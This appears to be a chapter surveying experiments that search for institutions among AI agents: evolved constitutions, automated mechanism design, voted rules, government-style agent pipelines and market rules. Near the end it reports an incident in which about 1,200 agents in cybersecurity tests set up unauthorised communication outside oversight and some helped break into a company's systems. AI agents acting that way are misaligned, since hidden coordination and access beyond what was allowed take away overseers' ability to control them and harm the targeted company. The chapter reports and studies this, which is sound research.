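All five towns in Emergence World started with the same laws, so the experiment could not show whether other laws would have worked better. Researchers can test this by sampling the space of institutions. They write an institution as a list of rules, in plain English or in code, run a group of agents under it and score the result. Then they change the rules and try again.

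A search that keeps only the highest-scoring rules can get stuck on variations of one idea. *MadEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to improve algorithms in cosmology, describes keeping an archive of good solutions sorted by their traits as a remedy. The standard method is MAP-Elites, which *DEI* (2026) credits to Mouret and Clune in 2015. Suppose we sort constitutions for a group of agents on a grid, by number of rules and by the share of time the agents spend talking. One cycle of the search works as follows.

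1. The program picks a constitution from the grid. This one has five rules and a score of 0.40, and agents following it talk 30% of the time.
2. A language model changes it, for example by adding a rule against unnecessary messages.
3. A group of agents runs under the new version. They talk 5% of the time and score 0.25.
4. The program finds the cell for six rules and 5% talking. If the cell is empty or holds a constitution with a lower score, the new version takes it.

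The grid keeps the new constitution as the best quiet constitution with six rules so far, whereas a search for the single best score would have discarded it. A later change to it might score 0.50. After many cycles, the grid shows the best score found for each combination of traits, including combinations that no society has tried.

### Mechanisms designed by computer

In 2002, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm introduced automated mechanism design, in which a computer works out the best rules for one situation. Someone gives it a list of possible outcomes, the preferences each participant might have, the probability of each preference, and a goal such as the highest total benefit. The computer looks for the best way to assign an outcome to every combination of reported preferences, on the condition that nobody gains by lying. The revelation principle allows the computer to ignore mechanisms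 in which people lie.

Sandholm's *Automated Mechanism Design* gives the example of a divorcing couple who own a painting. Each spouse has a 20% chance of being strongly attached to it. Getting the painting is worth 100 to an attached spouse and 2 to an indifferent one. Hanging it in a museum as joint property is worth half as much, and losing it to the other spouse is worth nothing. Burning it is worth −10 to each of them.

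If honesty has to be the best policy whatever the other spouse reports, the computer can do no better than always giving the painting to the same person, which yields an average total benefit of 21.6. If honesty only has to be best when the other spouse is honest too, the computer finds a better rule, which raises the average to about 32.5.

| | Husband reports indifference | Husband reports attachment |
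|---|---|---|
| Wife reports indifference | museum | husband gets it |
| Wife reports attachment | wife gets it | burn it |

Nobody wants the painting burned, but the threat of burning it stops an indifferent spouse from exaggerating. On average, that spouse gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 by being honest and 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 by claiming to be attached. Few human arbitrators would propose this rule, but the computer could choose burning only because someone had included it in the list of four outcomes.

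The same system, described in *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*, also reinvented Myerson's auction, which earns the seller of a single item the most money on average. Unlike a language model, the program was not trained on writing about auctions, so this is a real rediscovery. It is some evidence for the narrow answer, although the researchers had already supplied the item, the bidders and the possibility of payment.

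Neural networks later made it possible to search sets of options too large to list. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. One network, the AI Economist, set taxes in a simulated economy and arrived at a well-known theory of optimal tax rates. It also taxed low incomes at up to 80%, which voters would probably reject.

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a DeepMind study, used a neural network to search for a way of sharing money that people would vote for. In its game, four people received coins and could pay some into a common fund, which grew before the network shared it out. One player might receive 10 coins per round and the others as few as 2. Equal sharing discouraged the rich player from contributing, and sharing in proportion to contributions gave the poorer majority little. The researchers trained the network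 on simulated players that imitated how people had played and voted.

The network learned to reward contributions relative to what each player had, so that giving 1 coin out of 2 counted as much as giving 5 out of 10. It also withheld money from players who gave only a small share. New groups of players preferred this scheme to those of the researchers and of people who took the network's place. Tacchetti and colleagues call it a hybrid of ideas from opposite ends of the political spectrum, so it was a new combination of existing ideas. In later work, a network that started from a random scheme beat strong human designs after about seven rounds of voting. None of these schemes is guaranteed to hold up against participants who try to exploit it.

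### Evolved constitutions

Language models can search through rules written in plain English. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six language-model agents on a 36-square grid, in two teams of three. Over 40 turns, one team had to collect 150 units of wood, and the other had to collect 120 units of stone and 30 of gems. Each turn, an agent could take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, attacking, stealing or sending a message. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that had deposited least, so at most two of the six survived.

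Kumar and colleagues scored each society as

S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict,

where productivity is the completed share of the two projects. Since survival cannot exceed one third, the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search began with a constitution that told agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put themselves first. Three populations of ten constitutions evolved side by side for 30 rounds and exchanged their best members every five rounds. In each round, a language model read a constitution and its results and wrote a revision, which the researchers tested in two simulations.

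| Constitution | Score | Projects completed | Share of actions that were messages or gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial starting rules | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Human-written ("be helpful, harmless and honest") | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The top rule tells agents to immediately deposit any resource their team needs, and a lower one tells them to broadcast a message only when they find a square with at least two needed units. Under the human-written rules, an agent holding wood might announce that it was about to deposit the wood instead of doing so. Kumar and colleagues attribute the evolved society's silence to the predictability of its agents, since an agent that sees a teammate carrying wood already knows what the teammate will do next.

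The silence also depends on the game, because sending a message used up a turn. The comparison with Claude is not entirely fair, because Claude had one attempt while the search had 30 rounds of feedback. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print doesn't mention the score. It also describes agents as able to carry only one resource at a time, when in fact they could carry any number.

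The 91% completion figure is hard to reconcile with the published rules. If each agent gathers one unit per turn, six agents can gather at most 240 units in 40 turns, even if the overseer eliminates nobody and they never stop to deposit anything. The projects need 300. Either the agents could gather faster or the paper measures completion some other way.

This search tested only about 90 constitutions, a small sample of the institution space. Its grid sorted them by number of rules and by score, so it preserved variety only in the number of rules. The winning constitution reads like a good work routine and doesn't cover who owns, owes or judges anything. Luck also affected the results. Of three searches with a single population, one ended above 0.5 and one got stuck at 0.255 with agents that kept broadcasting, while both searches with three populations ended above 0.5.

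### Rules that agents vote for

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared evolved rules with rules that agents made for themselves. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. The three settings were a longer version of the grid, a market in which agents swapped goods, and a public goods game. In the public goods game, six agents received 10 tokens per round and could put some into a pool, which grew by half and was then shared equally. They could also spend a token to take three from another agent. The table gives average scores over ten runs, again with a ceiling of about 0.6.

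| Setting | No constitution | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, pool grows by half | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pool shrinks by a quarter | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| Swapping goods | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules for the public goods game required agents to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they would, and punish anyone who gave less. Niranjani and colleagues then changed the game so that the pool shrank, and agents who each contributed 10 tokens got back only 7.5. The evolved rules went from best to worst. Agents that voted on their rules could change them in response. A new search might also have adapted the rules, so the result partly shows the danger of leaving any rules fixed.

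In 30 runs, no group of voting agents proposed that agents should pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. But 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties, such as automatic deductions, that the simulation didn't carry out. The instructions for the search also discussed free-riding and punishment at length. And punishment can't explain much of why agents contributed under the evolved rules, because they spent practically no tokens on it. They seem to have contributed because a rule required it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same rules would work among agents that disobey.

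Voting can also block rules that a group needs. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery and wrote their laws as short computer programs. When fish were plentiful, the community lasted and nobody starved in 52.5% of runs without lawmaking and 75% of runs with it. When the lake could not feed everyone, those figures were 0 and 2.5%. Agents often drafted laws that would exile someone so that the rest could eat, then voted them down. In a controlled replay, the same exile law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55% when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. The institutions that agents adopt may therefore depend on the design of the ballot.

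### Old institutions with new agents

In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) based seven ways of organising AI agents on historical governments instead of evolving rules. In the version based on China's Tang dynasty, for example, one agent drafts a plan, a reviewer can send it back, and six "ministries" carry it out in parallel. The table gives average scores, in percent, on 23 tasks such as drafting emails and managing files.

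| Government | How work flows | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | one agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | a chain of specialists | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | a chain of specialists | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | a longer chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | a reviewer can return the plan | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
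| United States | five reviews, each able to end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | four domains work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | seven voters judge a proposal | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Each model did best under a different government. The Tang system came first on MiniMax but last on Gemini, where a single agent scored more than twice as high as the Tang system. On Kimi, the Tang system's reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps before it approved a plan.

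These rankings may not be stable. On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the best and worst arrangements for each model were only 8 to 12 points apart, and the Soviet system went from worst to best on Kimi. Fei and colleagues evaluated each combination once, so chance may explain some of the differences. The agents also had no rival interests, and none could seize power or evade a tax, so the experiment tested ways of dividing up work more than forms of government.

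In August 2026, a market experiment tested agents whose interests did conflict. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, assigned four buyers different values for an item (100, 90, 70 and 50) and four sellers different costs (30, 45, 65 and 85). The most they could gain together was 120, from three trades (70 + 45 + 5). Chupilkin varied only the rules of exchange.

| Rules of exchange | Share of possible gains achieved |
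|---|---|
| Call market: everyone submits a sealed offer and a central rule matches them | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction: agents arrive in turn and accept or post an offer | 71.5% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% |
| Random pairs make one proposal each | 56.4% |

Most of the gains went to the side that did not post prices. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but 14.3% when buyers did. The models also did well in different markets. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains in the call market but 35.2% in the continuous auction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4% in the continuous auction but 33.2% in random pairs.

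All five are markets, so they count as one institution by function, but their outcomes differ greatly. The best choice also depends on who is trading, even though none of these agents could copy itself or read another's code. These results support a modest version of the wide answer, in which agents use familiar institutions in unfamiliar proportions. Chupilkin tested a single set of values with models from 2025, and newer models might trade well under any of the rules.

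### What these searches can and cannot find

A search can find only institutions that its language can express and its agents can carry out. Plain English can express almost any rule, but the agents in Kumar and colleagues' grid had only nine kinds of action. They could not copy themselves, so a rule about who inherits a copy's debts would have had no effect. Rehm's agents could write any program that changed only catch limits, penalties, accounts, the treasury or membership. Neither search could have found the heir institution, in which an agent and its copy share a single duty, unless researchers had first added the missing moves.

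Which institutions count as viable depends on the score. Kumar and colleagues rewarded wood, stone and gems, so they found a productive society. They checked that the evolved rules would still outscore the human-written and adversarial ones if the score were weighted differently, but a search guided by those weights might have produced different rules. To find institutions that resist cheats, researchers could replace one of the six agents with one that ignores the constitution and score what the other five achieve.

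Here one language model proposes the rules and others follow them, so researchers have to distinguish recalling an institution from rediscovering it in both the proposer and the followers. The older optimisation programs avoid this problem but can handle only small, formal settings.

The 90 constitutions are a tiny sample of those that can be written in the search's language, unlike the complete enumerations of reputation norms. Failing to find unfamiliar institutions this way would therefore be only weak evidence that none exist.

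### Matched populations

Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (November 2026) proposed a larger programme of experiments. Human societies with different rules also differ in their people, wealth and history, so the effects of the rules are hard to isolate. With artificial agents, researchers could give each population the same models, tasks and resources, and vary only the rules.

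Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing. Agents in one population would have to review other papers before submitting their own, while agents in another would review voluntarily. Researchers could plant errors in some manuscripts and count how many each population catches. They would separately measure whether the agents keep to the goals people set, because an institution could make agents both more productive and harder to control. Törnberg already runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents with a machine-readable constitution and a public log of decisions.

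Such experiments would also have to record what agents do outside the official rules. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, so nobody had given them an institution to use. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

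Törnberg bases seven design principles on theories of human institutions, so testing them would mostly compare familiar designs. To learn how large the space of institutions is, researchers would also need to vary what the agents can do. They could search for rules in two populations, matched except that only one can copy its members. It would be evidence for a wide space if the copying population did best under rules outside every named family, and those rules still worked when some agents cheated. If ordinary contracts and a registered legal identity for each group of copies worked just as well, the result would favour a narrow space. That result would be stronger evidence if the same search had already rediscovered a known institution for copies.

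Researchers could also count how often separate searches agree. Suppose 50 searches each report their best institution. If only one family of institutions appears exactly once among the 50, the Good–Turing estimate gives a 2% chance that the next search will find a new family. If 30 families appear exactly once, the chance is 60%. Galton's problem applies here too, because language models are trained on much the same human writing. Agreement between the searches would therefore be weaker evidence for a narrow space than disagreement would be for a wide one.
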